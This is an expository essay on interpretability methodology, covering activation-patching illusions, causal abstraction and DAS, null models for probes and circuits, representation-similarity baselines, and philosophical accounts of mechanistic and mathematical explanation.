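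Makelov and colleagues studied factual recall by patching activations from "The Colosseum is in" into "The Eiffel Tower is in" to make GPT-2 XL answer "Rome". Patching along a direction in an MLP often worked, but the effect vanished when they removed the direction's ineffective part or patched the whole MLP. This matters for ROME, which changes a fact by making a small edit to one MLP's weights. Other researchers had noticed that ROME edits work even in layers that do not seem to store the fact. Makelov and colleagues found that a ROME edit in layers 20 to 35 is nearly equivalent to an intervention along one direction. A successful edit is therefore poor evidence that the fact was stored where the edit was made.

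"Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?" argues that most MLPs between two communicating parts of a circuit should contain directions that can be patched to change the model's output, even if the model doesn't normally use them. The MLP reads the residual stream, so its activations usually differ along some direction with whatever feature the stream carries. Its output weights can usually map another direction to the vector that later components respond to. Patching along the sum of these two directions changes the output. Random weights have both properties too, for the same reason that a random linear map preserves a ring.

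### Whether this is an illusion

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Zhengxuan Wu, Atticus Geiger and colleagues (2024) rejected the word "illusion" and called the directions discoveries about distributed representations. (A different Wu led the study of group multiplication.) Geiger, who had led the development of DAS, later co-authored the conference version of Makelov's paper.

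Their main objection is that even a faithful direction can fail once its ineffective part is removed. In the small network, unit 3 is the direction (0, 0, 1). It is the sum of (0, 0.4, 0.2), which affects the output, and (0, −0.4, 0.8), which does not, because 2 × −0.4 + 0.8 = 0. Patching only the effective part raises the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5, so the check would reject unit 3.

This calculation leaves the effective part at its reduced length, whereas Makelov and colleagues rescale it to length 1. Wu and colleagues write in a footnote that rescaling would make unit 3 look worse, but it makes unit 3 look better. The rescaled vector is (0, 2, 1)/√5, and patching along it gives (1, 1.6, 1.8) and an output of 5, so Wu and colleagues' counterexample fails. However, the check does not reject (1, 1, 0) either, because in a network with only one output, the effective parts of the two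 directions rescale to the same vector and the check cannot distinguish between them.

Nothing in the small network's behaviour singles out unit 3 either. We could describe the hidden layer by the perpendicular directions (1, 1, 0), (1, −1, 2) and (1, −1, −1) instead of the three units. Movement along (1, −1, 2) has no effect on the output, and the activation (x, 0, x) never has a component along (1, −1, −1). In these coordinates, (1, 1, 0) carries the signal, and unit 3 is a combination of the other two directions. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge this. Their argument depends on treating a network's components as its real parts, which they defend for language models by arguing that attention heads and MLPs do different kinds of work.

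Wu and colleagues also criticise the experiments. They regard a patch that changes 4.2% of answers as a failure to find anything, and report values around 85% in their own work on another model. They add that the lead can fall sharply when little has changed. For example, a patch that lowers the correct name's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 halves the lead but doesn't change the answer. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that circuits often spread a signal over several components, so one component that halves the lead matters. The original lead was also large, with average odds of about 33 to 1.

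The criticism of the factual recall experiment is stronger. Makelov and colleagues fitted each direction to a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues point out that such a direction only has to make the model return the other answer, and would probably not work for any other fact.

On the name task, the reply is less convincing. A search through random weights does at least as well, which should not happen if the direction in the MLP reflected something GPT-2 had learned there. The two groups agree that the patch influences the output, but the random-weights result suggests that this influence does not depend on anything the MLP learned.

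### Matching a network to an algorithm

DAS is part of causal abstraction, a framework that defines when a network implements an algorithm. The algorithm is a set of variables, each computed from earlier ones. In an interchange intervention, researchers run the algorithm on one input but give one variable the value it would have on another input. They make the corresponding change in the network and compare its output with the algorithm's.

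In one task, the input is two pairs of objects, and the answer is yes if both pairs match or neither does. A natural algorithm first decides whether each pair matches, then compares the two results. For the input AA, BC, the left pair matches and the right pair does not, so the answer is no. Replacing the left result with the one from DE, FF, where the left pair does not match, changes the answer to yes. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such replacements after which the network gives the same answer as the algorithm.

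A network's variables need not correspond to single neurons, so researchers use an alignment map, an invertible function that expresses the activation in new coordinates. They replace some of these coordinates with their values from the other input, apply the inverse map, and run the rest of the network. DAS uses rotations, so it replaces the activation's components along certain directions, but the definition allows any invertible map.

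Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without such a limit the test is empty. Any algorithm for a task matches any network perfectly under five conditions:

1. The possible inputs can be counted, as strings of text can.
2. No two inputs produce the same activation in any layer.
3. In every layer, each possible output has some activation that would produce it.
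4. The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to assign a separate group to each of the algorithm's variables.
5. The network solves the task.

An unrestricted map can act as a lookup table. Every input has its own activation, so the map can encode the algorithm's variables for each input in separate coordinates. An interchange usually creates a combination of coordinates that no real input has. The map can send this combination back to any unused activation, including one that makes the network give the algorithm's answer. The map then computes the answer, and the network only has to output it.

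Most of these conditions are mild. Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers with random weights almost surely satisfy the second condition, if one ignores rounding. The third can fail because some language models may be unable to produce certain tokens. Untrained networks do not meet the fifth, so the case against them relies on experiments.

In these experiments, the non-linear maps were invertible neural networks. On the task with two pairs, such a map reached over 80% accuracy with a small network with random weights, compared with about 50% for guessing. On the name task, the maps reached 100% with untrained Pythia language models of every size tested, from 31 million to 410 million parameters. They also fitted the algorithm, though less accurately, to the trained models with 31 and 70 million parameters, which never learn the task. The largest model began to learn the task only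 after about 3,000 training steps, but a map with eight layers was nearly perfect from the start.

The theorem guarantees that a map exists, but training may not find it, and it may not work on new inputs. No map did better than chance for an algorithm that copies the first object and computes the answer from there. Accuracy on the name task was low when the test names did not appear in the training sentences, because what the map had learned about particular names did not carry over to others.

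### Why linear maps help, and what they assume

A rotation in 16 dimensions has only 120 adjustable numbers, which must work for every pair of inputs, so it can't act as a lookup table and it can fail. On the task with two pairs, the accuracy of linear maps fell substantially in the network's third layer, while non-linear maps remained nearly perfect. With the largest Pythia model, linear maps came close to perfect only at the end of training, roughly following the model's own performance. Testing with linear maps is therefore informative, because it rejects most untrained networks and accepts trained ones.

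That content depends on the assumption that networks store an algorithm's variables along straight directions. If a linear map fails, the network may not use the algorithm, or it may use it but store the variables on a curve. Researchers cannot check the assumption with the same test, because the test relies on it. A more flexible map could find curved variables, but a good fit would then be weaker evidence that the network uses the algorithm. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to make this trade-off, which researchers had already faced with probes. They lean towards the linear view because the scores of linear maps track the models' performance, but say they cannot turn this intuition into an argument. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, which suggests that even they can learn part of a task.

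The linearity assumption has some independent support, since most layers begin with a linear map and can easily use information that such a map can extract. However, some small recurrent networks store a sequence of symbols in a way that no linear map can separate. The direction of each vector gives the symbol, and its order of magnitude gives the position. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, knew of no comparable case in a pretrained large language model, but this is only weak evidence for linearity because most searches have looked for linear variables.

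Geiger and colleagues connect the theorem to an older dispute in philosophy. Hilary Putnam and John Searle had argued that if any map from physical states to computational states is allowed, ordinary objects implement almost any program. Geiger and colleagues accept much of this conclusion. In their view, a network implements an algorithm if some map, however complicated, makes the interventions work, because the map gives real control over the network. But an implementation explains the network's behaviour only if it helps predict what the network will do on new inputs or after further training.

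This shifts the burden of proof from the intervention to predictions, which can be checked. If a child compares pairs of shapes and faces by the algorithm above, the child should also be able to compare pairs of arrows. Geiger and colleagues cite evidence that variables found with linear maps help to predict a language model's answers to unusual versions of a task. The failure on new names shows that prediction can also expose a map that overfits. But the direction in GPT-2's MLP worked on new names and templates, so success on new inputs of the same kind is not enough to show that an intervention has found the mechanism.

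### Maps that join unrelated directions

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, November 2026) showed that linear maps can also succeed for an algorithm that a network does not use. The researchers invented a false rule of English, in which a masculine subject takes a singular verb and a feminine subject takes a plural one, as in "The woman next to the counter are". Pythia-1B does not follow this rule, but they found a linear map under which swapping the subject's gender strongly shifted the model's preference between singular and plural verbs.

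The model has one direction that separates men from women and another that controls the verb. The map connects them, so a difference in gender pushes the model towards a plural verb. The model can ordinarily use both directions, unlike units 1 and 2 of the small network. The map consisted of a rotation and a linear transformation of just two coordinates. Rotations alone had a weaker and less consistent effect, but the researchers prove that rotations can produce the same false match under stricter conditions.

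The second example, unlike the gender rule, was a plausible hypothesis about the mechanism. Llama-3.1-8B adds two-digit numbers with over 99% accuracy, and it might use a variable that records whether to carry a one. If so, replacing this variable in 27 + 64 with its value from 18 + 11, which has no carry, should change the answer from 91 to 81. The slightly more flexible map could produce this effect reliably, although rotations could not.

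Removing the two dimensions that the map used lowered accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing two random dimensions left it at 99.1%. Other parts of the model may have compensated for the loss, so this does not prove that the dimensions are unused. It is more telling that, with the same information about carrying, the researchers could also train maps that shifted the answer by amounts other than 10, which we would have no reason to expect from a real carry variable.

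The position of the unpatched activations also helped distinguish these cases. For real subject-verb agreement, activations for sentences with singular and plural subjects already lay in the regions that produce the matching verbs. For the false rule and the carry variable, the activations lay in a region where the output did not change, and the intervention moved them out of it. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) calls a unit or direction a hidden pathway if it is inactive on natural inputs but affects behaviour under an intervention. The paper adds that leaving the natural range can be harmless. In the small network, for example, even the patch to unit 3 gives (1, 0, 5), which no input produces.

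Researchers can test for a false match by running the same search for an algorithm they know the network does not use. If the search succeeds about as well for that algorithm, its success for the proposed one is not evidence of a mechanism. Even if every match were genuine, several circuits could still account for the same behaviour.

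## Choosing a null model

One of many ways to build a null model is to search for a rule that a model does not follow, such as the false rule about gender and verbs. Each kind of null model removes something different, so the right choice depends on which alternative explanation a sceptic proposes. Suppose the sceptic thinks a probe only reads which words are in the input. Shuffling the probe's labels will not test this, because the probe will do badly on shuffled labels whether or not the sceptic is right. An untrained network is a better comparison, because its activations still contain information about the words but nothing that training added.

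### The dead salmon

In 2009, Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. As *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux and colleagues, 2025) recounts, an analysis standard at the time found places in the salmon's brain whose activity seemed to predict the emotional situations.

The mistake was ignoring multiple comparisons. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as strong as the observed one if the null model is correct. Researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05, so a test for a nonexistent effect gives a false alarm about 5% of the time. With 20 independent tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, and a brain scan involves thousands of tests. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides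 the significance threshold by the number of tests. For 20 tests, the threshold becomes 0.0025, which keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5%.

The researchers repeated the demonstration on BERT, a language model, with random weights. They ran it on 300 sentences from film reviews and looked for principal components that correlated with whether a review was positive. Some components passed the test without a correction for multiple comparisons, and the researchers expect that a correction would remove them. A probe also predicted the sentiment of held-out sentences better than chance, which multiple comparisons cannot explain. Random layers roughly preserve differences between inputs, so the probe can still use words such as "awful".

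The paper distinguishes four ways in which an explanation of a network can fail:

- Estimation error: the result changes with the random seed, the dataset or the settings, or the researchers did not correct for multiple comparisons.
- Misspecification: even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits the network poorly.
- Non-identifiability: several incompatible explanations fit equally well.
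- A mismatch between measurement and claim: for example, researchers measure whether a probe can read a concept, then report that the network computes it.

The random BERT example involves both estimation error and a mismatch. Null models help most with mismatches. They cannot resolve non-identifiability, because two incompatible explanations may both outperform the same null model.

### P-values from surrogates

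Suppose researchers compare a result with B surrogates, which can be datasets or whole networks. If b of them score at least as high as the real system, the p-value is

p = (1 + b) / (1 + B)

With 20 surrogates, p is 1/21, or 0.048, if none of them reaches the real score, and 2/21, or 0.095, if one does. The formula adds 1 to both b and the number of surrogates because, under the null model, the real score is one more draw, with a 1/21 chance of being the highest. If no surrogate reached the real score, dividing b by 20 would give a p-value of zero, which no finite number of surrogates can justify.

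Twenty surrogates are therefore just enough for one test. To test 12 layers with a Bonferroni correction, researchers would need a p-value of at most 0.05/12, which takes at least 239 surrogates. They need less computation if they record each surrogate's highest score in any layer and compare the real network's highest score with those. Each surrogate then has the same 12 chances of a high score by luck as the real network, so 20 surrogates are enough again. Researchers who search for the best layer, direction or circuit likewise have to run the same search on every surrogate.

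### What each null model keeps and destroys

| Null model | Keeps | Destroys | Claim it can test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | The activations and the number of examples with each label | Any link between activations and labels | The score is better than chance or overfitting would give |
| Control task | The activations, and a fixed label for each word | The meaning of the labels | The probe does more than memorise words |
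| Random directions of matched length | The size of the change to the activation | The choice of direction | The effect depends on this direction, not only on the size of the disturbance |
| Random rotation of the activations | All lengths, distances and angles | The match with individual units and with later layers' weights | Individual units, or the directions that later layers read, are special |
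| Untrained network | The inputs and the architecture | Everything learned | Training produced the pattern |
| One re-initialised layer | Everything learned elsewhere | What that layer learned | The pattern depends on what that layer learned |
| Partly trained checkpoint | The architecture and what the network learned early | What the network learns later | The pattern appears together with the ability it should explain |
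| Simpler model trained on the same data | The statistics that the simpler model can learn | Any processing that only the larger model can do | The pattern requires more than those statistics |

Earlier cases used several of these null models. Makelov and colleagues re-initialised a single MLP in GPT-2, and word2vec was the simpler model for the geometry of months and animals. Other null models keep chosen statistics of a recording, like the tensor maximum entropy surrogates, or restrict the method of analysis, like the frozen autoencoders.

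Most of these comparisons take little compute. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, rotating the activations, re-initialising one block or shuffling the labels doesn't require retraining the network and takes at most about one extra run of it.

### Control tasks for probes

A probe that labels words by part of speech can do well on new text just by memorising the label for each word. If an activation identifies the word as "the", the probe only needs the memorised label for "the". Shuffling the labels does not reveal this, because when every occurrence of a word gets its own random label, a probe that relies on memorisation will also fail on new text.

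Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, therefore gave each word a random label and kept it the same at every occurrence. A probe can learn this control task only by memorising the label of each word. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. On the first layer of ELMo, an early language model, they obtained these percentages:

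| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP with 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real labels, but the large MLP can learn meaningless labels nearly as well. Its high accuracy is therefore much weaker evidence about ELMo than the linear probe's. Dropout, the most popular way of limiting a probe, did not reliably make the MLPs more selective.

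Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes recognise individual words more easily in the first layer.

If so, the control task measures the activations as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) supports this, since it reports that control-task accuracy dropped substantially when the researchers switched to a model with random weights. A layer can therefore look more selective just because it preserves word identity less clearly. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) adds that control tasks are unlike real language, because a lookup table solves them, whereas a word such as "run" can be a noun or a verb. Selectivity is more reliable for comparing probes on the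 same activations than for comparing layers or models.

Barez and colleagues reasonably take high selectivity as a sign that the activations encode the property. But high selectivity does not show that the network's layers computed the property, because a probe can be selective by reading the learned embeddings, which already place nouns near other nouns.

### Trained networks against random ones

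*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* compares probes on trained networks with probes on 100 randomised copies to separate what the layers compute from what was already in the input. The sentiment probe beat guessing by a wide margin in every layer of trained BERT, but the researchers could not distinguish it from probes on the randomised copies in any layer. The gap between the trained and randomised networks widened in later layers, and the test used only 1,000 sentences, so a larger test might show a difference.

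For parts of speech, only BERT's middle layers did significantly better than the randomised copies. The other layers may still contain this information. Much of it comes from the words themselves and survives random layers, so the comparison measures only what training added.

The third test used a small language model, Pythia-160m, and the place names from Gurnee and Tegmark's study of maps. This time the randomised copies kept the learned embeddings. A probe on the embeddings alone predicted coordinates with an R² of about 0.45, which random layers lowered to about 0.38 by the last layer. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and by the last layer the difference was about 25 times the random copies' standard deviation. The layers therefore contribute to the map, but most of what the probe reads was already in the embeddings. If the researchers had randomised the embeddings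 as well, they might have credited the layers with everything the probe reads.

### Six circuits against random ones

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) tests six circuits from earlier papers. Two came from small transformers that a compiler had built from programs, so the correct circuit was known. Researchers had found the other four in trained models. One continues repeated sequences, one solves the Mary and John task in GPT-2 small, one completes "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year, and one predicts variable names in the documentation of Python functions.

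An ideal circuit would pass three strict tests. It should do better than the full model about as often as it does worse, removing it should leave nothing in the model that predicts the full model's performance, and it should have no unnecessary connections. To test each connection, the researchers compared the effect of removing it with the effect of removing a connection from a random path that they had added to the circuit, with a Bonferroni correction for the number of connections. In an easier test, they checked whether removing the circuit does more harm than removing a random circuit of the same size.

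| Circuit | How often it beats the full model | Removal leaves nothing relevant | No unnecessary connections | Removal does more harm than removing a random circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled circuits | Performs identically | Pass | Pass | Not reported |
| Repeated sequences | 3% | Pass | Pass | Yes |
| Mary and John | 24% | Fail | Fail | Yes |
| Later year | 7% | Fail | Fail | Yes |
| Variable names | 10% | Fail | Unclear | No |

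None of the four circuits from trained models matched the full model, which would have required beating it on 40 to 60% of examples. The minimality result for the variable-name circuit is unclear. The main results list it as a pass, but an appendix reports that fewer than half of the circuit's connections mattered significantly. For the later-year task, the researchers could remove about half of the circuit's connections without making it less faithful to the model.

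The two circuits in GPT-2 still reproduced the model's behaviour better than random circuits with 90% of the model's connections, and the two in smaller models did better than random circuits with 30% of their connections. Shi and colleagues conclude that all four circuits fall short of the ideal but are not arbitrary parts of the network.

A large effect from removing a proposed circuit is not enough, however, to show that the circuit is good. In the two GPT-2 tasks, removing the circuit did more harm than removing the whole model when the researchers replaced the missing activations with ones from altered inputs, but not when they set those activations to zero.

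Shi and colleagues also took each circuit as given, so their tests do not show whether another search would have found the same one. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) resampled the input data 100 times and repeated the whole search each time. They also varied the wording of the prompts and the settings of the method. Nearly all of these changes produced substantially different circuits. A circuit can outperform random circuits and still depend heavily on the examples used to find it.

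### Similarity that comes from dimension

Choosing a baseline is also difficult when researchers compare two networks. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that as AI models improve, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality. They gave 1,024 images to vision models and the matching captions to language models. For each image, they found the ten nearest images in the vision model and measured what fraction of their captions were among the ten nearest to its own caption in the language model. The overlap was larger for better language models and reached 0.16, where 1 is perfect agreement. Unrelated models would score 10/1,023, or about 0.01.

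Other measures have a much higher baseline. Linear centred kernel alignment (CKA) subtracts the average activation in each model, computes the two Gram matrices and takes the cosine between them, treating each table as one long vector. If the activations are independent random vectors with n inputs and d dimensions, we might expect a score near zero. But each vector's inner product with itself is about d, while its inner product with another vector is typically only about √d. Both tables therefore have large values on the diagonal, which makes them similar. The diagonal contributes nd² to their inner product, and the other entries cancel on average. The squared length of each table is about nd² + n²d, so the cosine is about

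nd² / (nd² + n²d) = d / (n + d)

For 1,024 inputs, two unrelated models score about 0.5 if they have 1,024 dimensions and 0.8 if they have 4,096. Real activations vary mostly along fewer directions, so the inflation is smaller, and d should be the effective dimensionality from the first section. The inflation still tends to grow with model width, which makes larger models look more alike.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies this effect and a second one that grows with depth. Researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Two 10-layer models have 100 pairs of layers, and two 30-layer models have 900. If the scores were independent and normally distributed, the highest would be on average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean with 100 pairs and 3.2 with 900.

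To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled which caption went with which image, using the same shuffle for all layers, and recorded the highest score over all pairs of layers. They repeated this many times and set the new zero at the score that only 5% of shuffles exceeded. If that threshold is 0.5, a raw score of 0.6 becomes (0.6 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5), or 0.2.

They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correction lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for the overlap between neighbours stayed near 0.85. The re-test therefore undermines the evidence from CKA but supports the measure Huh and colleagues mainly used. They had chosen it partly because CKA showed only a very weak trend in their early tests.

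Gröger and colleagues compared neighbour overlap with CKA and concluded that models converge only on local neighbourhoods. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) replies that this comparison mixes up two differences, because neighbour overlap is local and ignores exact distances, whereas CKA is global and depends on them. The paper adds a global measure that ignores distances. It connects all the points in each model with the shortest possible network of links and counts the links the two networks share. After the same correction, this overlap also grew with model size, but the trend flattened when the lengths of the shared links had to match closely. Models thus seem to agree increasingly on which items belong together, but much less on how far apart they are.

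### Null models that are too weak

A null model is too weak if it lacks more than the proposed mechanism, because the real system can then score higher for other reasons. Shuffling captions across all the images destroys every relationship between images and captions, including coarse ones. Suppose that a vision model and a language model both sort the 1,024 items into the same 16 categories of 64, and that each item's neighbours are random within its category. Each item's ten neighbours then come from the same 63 candidates in both models, so the expected overlap is 10/63, or 0.16. This is as high as the best score that Huh and colleagues reported, and far above what a shuffle would give.

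The overlap would then fall as the sample grew, because each category would contain more candidates. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) reports that agreement on the single nearest neighbour between vision and language models shrank about 50-fold in larger samples, while agreement within one modality shrank at most twofold. It concludes that the original evidence is consistent with shared broad categories rather than detailed agreement. A better null model for this question would shuffle captions only within categories, so that a photograph of a dog gets the caption of another dog photograph. If the real pairs still scored higher, the models would have to agree on more than the categories.

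Random directions can be too weak a null model for a similar reason. Matching their length controls for the size of a disturbance, but activations may hardly vary along them. This was the case for the three random directions that Ransome removed from Llama's activations.

### Null models that contain the mechanism

A null model can also be too strong. Suppose a common input drives the two neurons from the first section. Surrogate data with the same covariance matrix as the recording will have the same main direction and the same 90% of the variance along it. The recording can therefore never exceed the surrogates on that measure, even though the common input exists.

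A random rotation of the activations is a poor null model for a linear probe, because the probe can undo the rotation by rotating its weights and perform just as well. A partly trained checkpoint or a simpler model may have already learned the proposed mechanism. If it shows the same pattern, researchers still have to find out whether it works in the same way.

Large random circuits can contain the proposed circuit. If each connection had a 90% chance of being included in a random circuit, about 35% of random circuits would contain all the connections of a proposed circuit with ten. Those random circuits might do as well as the proposed one because they include it. Shi and colleagues therefore estimated how often their random circuits contained the proposed circuit.

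### Failing to beat a null model

A mechanism may exist even if the result does not beat the null model. The test may have too few examples to detect it, or may measure something that the mechanism barely affects. This matters most when researchers count a non-significant difference as a success. The circuit for repeated sequences passed a test of whether removing it leaves nothing relevant, with a p-value of 0.67, but the test used only 40 passages. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how often this test misses a real dependence.

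Researchers can find out what a test would miss by adding a known effect to the data. Gröger and colleagues added a shared signal to artificial data and found that their method detected it more often as the signal grew stronger. If a test reliably detects an added effect of a certain size, a negative result is evidence against real effects of that size.

A larger sample does not help if the measurement cannot reveal the mechanism. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives an example with two units, A and B, which both copy an input of 0 or 1. The output is 1 if either unit is 1. Setting just one unit to 0 never changes the output, because the other still carries the signal, so ablating them one at a time cannot distinguish either from a unit that does nothing. A circuit with only A, one with only B and one with both all reproduce the network's normal behaviour perfectly. Setting A to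 1 when the input is 0 does change the output, which rules out the circuit with only B, and the same intervention on B rules out the circuit with only A.

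## What a mechanism must add to count as an explanation

A result that beats a good null model needs an explanation beyond the generic facts, but perhaps not the one the researchers proposed. For example, the rotations in motor cortex were stronger than those in surrogate data, but either a travelling wave or an autonomous dynamical system could produce them. The proposed mechanism therefore has to meet other reasonable criteria, none of which is enough by itself. It should predict something that the generic facts leave open, have parts whose alteration changes the behaviour in a specific way, and hold for new inputs or networks. The evidence should also rule out rival mechanisms.

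### Predictions that the generic facts leave open

An account that only redescribes the data can still make correct predictions. The experimenter who reported a "shared drive circuit" could predict that the two neurons will rise and fall together tomorrow, but so could anyone who knew only that they were correlated. A result supports a mechanism to the extent that the mechanism makes it more probable than the generic facts do. If smooth data produce a wave 95% of the time and the proposed oscillator always produces one, seeing a wave multiplies the odds in favour of the oscillator by only 1/0.95, or about 1.05. A result that smooth data would produce 1% of the time could multiply them by 100. The split between even and odd proton numbers in the nuclear embeddings was good evidence for this reason, since smoothness would have put that pattern last.

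*Evaluating Explanations*, by Kola Ayonrinde and Louis Jaburi, includes a related measure called co-explanation. It compares the probability that an explanation E gives to several observations together with the probabilities it gives to them separately:

log [P(x₁, x₂, … | E) / (P(x₁ | E) × P(x₂ | E) × …)]

Suppose the two neurons' counts follow a joint Gaussian distribution with a correlation of 0.8. Both are then above average on 40% of trials, compared with 25% if they were independent. On such a trial, the shared drive circuit improves on independence by log₂(0.40/0.25), or about 0.7 bits. But the bare statement that the correlation is 0.8 gives the same improvement, and so do all four wirings from the first section if their noise is Gaussian. No measure of fit to these counts can distinguish accounts that give them the same probabilities. To distinguish those accounts, the experimenter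 has to measure something else or change part of the system.

### Parts and what happens when they change

Kaplan and Craver (2011), in *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience*, argue that a model explains a phenomenon, rather than merely redescribing it, only if it plausibly maps onto the mechanism. Its variables should stand for the mechanism's parts, their activities and their organisation, and the dependencies between variables should match causal relations between the parts.

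One of the models they examine, the Haken–Kelso–Bunz model, concerns people who move two fingers in alternation. As they speed up, their fingers abruptly switch to moving in synchrony, and the model predicts this switch. But its variables are the relative timing of the fingers and the speed of movement, neither of which is part of the brain. By this standard, the model describes the switch accurately without explaining it.

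The rotation that jPCA fits to motor cortex has the same weakness. Each of its six variables is a mixture of many neurons, and no one has shown that the entries of its matrix correspond to connections between neurons. In the network that adds modulo 113, by contrast, researchers matched each step of the proposed algorithm to particular weights and activations.

The requirement can be too strict if only anatomical units count as parts. *Modeling and the autonomy of psychology* (2014) argues that a psychological model can explain if its components can be manipulated, if several techniques detect them, and if their operation would produce a wide range of phenomena. This view suits neural networks, where the working part is often a direction across many units.

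The philosopher James Woodward holds that an explanation must answer what-if questions by telling us how the outcome would change if someone intervened on the factors it cites. *Explanation in Neurobiology* (Woodward 2014) applies this approach to both mechanistic and non-mechanistic explanations. *The Problem of Extra-Mathematical Explanation* notes that the approach makes explanation a matter of degree, because one explanation can give more of the relevant what-if information than another.

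The covariance matrix of the two neurons contains no such information, but each of the four wirings does. Suppose an experimenter forces one neuron to fire 10 more spikes than usual and watches the other:

| Wiring | Change in neuron 2 when neuron 1 rises by 10 | Change in neuron 1 when neuron 2 rises by 10 |
|---|---|---|
| One common input | 0 | 0 |
| Neuron 1 drives neuron 2 | 8 | 0 |
| The neurons excite each other | 5 | 5 |
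| Two inputs with unequal weights | 0 | 0 |

Silencing an input distinguishes the two wirings that still fit the data equally well. Silencing the common input removes the correlation entirely, while silencing one of the two unequal inputs leaves the neurons perfectly correlated.

These predictions specify the size and direction of each effect. A vaguer prediction, that damage to a part will harm performance, is much easier to satisfy. Researchers ran a demanding test of this sort on Mistral 7B. When they moved an activation around the circle of weekdays, the answer changed to match the new day. Even a specific effect is not conclusive, because a search can find a direction that controls the output but that the network does not normally use that way.

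Work can be called "mechanistic" even if nobody has run such tests. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, find four uses of the word in interpretability research, and only the narrowest requires a causal claim. The broader technical sense covers any study of a model's internals, and the cultural senses cover any work produced by a certain community or by the whole field. Finding a circle or a grid in activations is mechanistic in the broader technical sense but not in the narrow one.

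### When mathematics does the explaining

A sceptic who says that a pattern "follows from linear algebra" usually means that nothing is left to explain, but one can reply that the linear algebra is the explanation. *What Makes a Scientific Explanation Distinctively Mathematical?* (Lange, 2013) defends explanations of this kind. For example, a mother fails to divide 23 strawberries equally among her three children without cutting any, because 23 is not divisible by three. In Lange's view, the numbers of strawberries and children explain her failure by making success mathematically impossible, which no causal law could do. The numbers are also among the causes of her failure, but that is not why they explain it.

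His most useful example is a double pendulum, in which one pendulum hangs from the weight of another. The simplest form has four resting positions, since each arm can either hang down or balance upright. We can derive these from the forces by finding where the potential energy has zero slope. If we add springs and use unevenly weighted arms, we have to redo the calculation and the resting positions may move, but there are still at least four.

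The general reason is that each arm returns to its starting position after a full turn, so the possible positions form the surface of a doughnut. For the energy on such a surface, a theorem says that, in the standard case,

minima − saddle points + maxima = 0

A double pendulum's potential energy must have at least one minimum and one maximum, and therefore at least two saddle points, so the pendulum has at least four resting positions. This argument does not depend on the particular forces. Lange argues that explaining two different double pendulums by separate force calculations would make their shared property look like a coincidence, when every double pendulum must have it.

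The waves that PCA finds are a similar case. They appear in gene frequencies across a continent, in vectors for the months and in Claude 3.5 Haiku's character counts. In all three, the similarity of two points depends mainly on the distance between them, and waves are eigenvectors, exactly or approximately, of any matrix with this property. This explains the resemblance better than separate accounts would. If researchers explained the gene waves by ancient migrations, the month waves by a built-in calendar and the character-count waves by a special counting device, the resemblance would seem to be a coincidence.

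The algebra can also answer what-if questions. For example, if similarity followed a branching tree instead of a ring, the components would be splits between branches, as they are for animals and plants. *Some Varieties of Non-Causal Explanation* (Woodward, 2018) explores accounts of explanation that keep what-if questions but drop the condition that the answers concern interventions, or that allow generalisations which hold for mathematical reasons. Linear algebra explains a good deal by that looser standard.

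### What the algebra leaves unexplained

On Lange's account, not every mathematical derivation is an explanation. Suppose someone asks why planets have elliptical orbits and is told that the distances from any point on an orbit to two fixed points add up to the same constant. Such a curve must be an ellipse, but Lange rejects this as an explanation because the constant sum is neither more necessary than a causal law nor something the question takes for granted. The answer only restates that the orbit is an ellipse, much as "shared drive" only renames a positive correlation.

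He also insists on separating broad questions from narrow ones. Some cicadas have life cycles that last a prime number of years, possibly because natural selection favoured those that avoided periodic predators. That explanation is causal, while mathematics alone explains only the narrower fact that prime cycles coincide less often with the predators' cycles. A 12-year cicada would meet a 4-year predator every 12 years, but a 13-year cicada would meet it only every 52 years.

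The explanation of the circle of months divides in the same way. Linear algebra explains why the words for months form a circle if their co-occurrence depends only on how far apart the months are in the yearly cycle. It does not explain why text has this property or why training preserves it. To explain those, we need causal facts about the seasonal habits of writers and the training objective.

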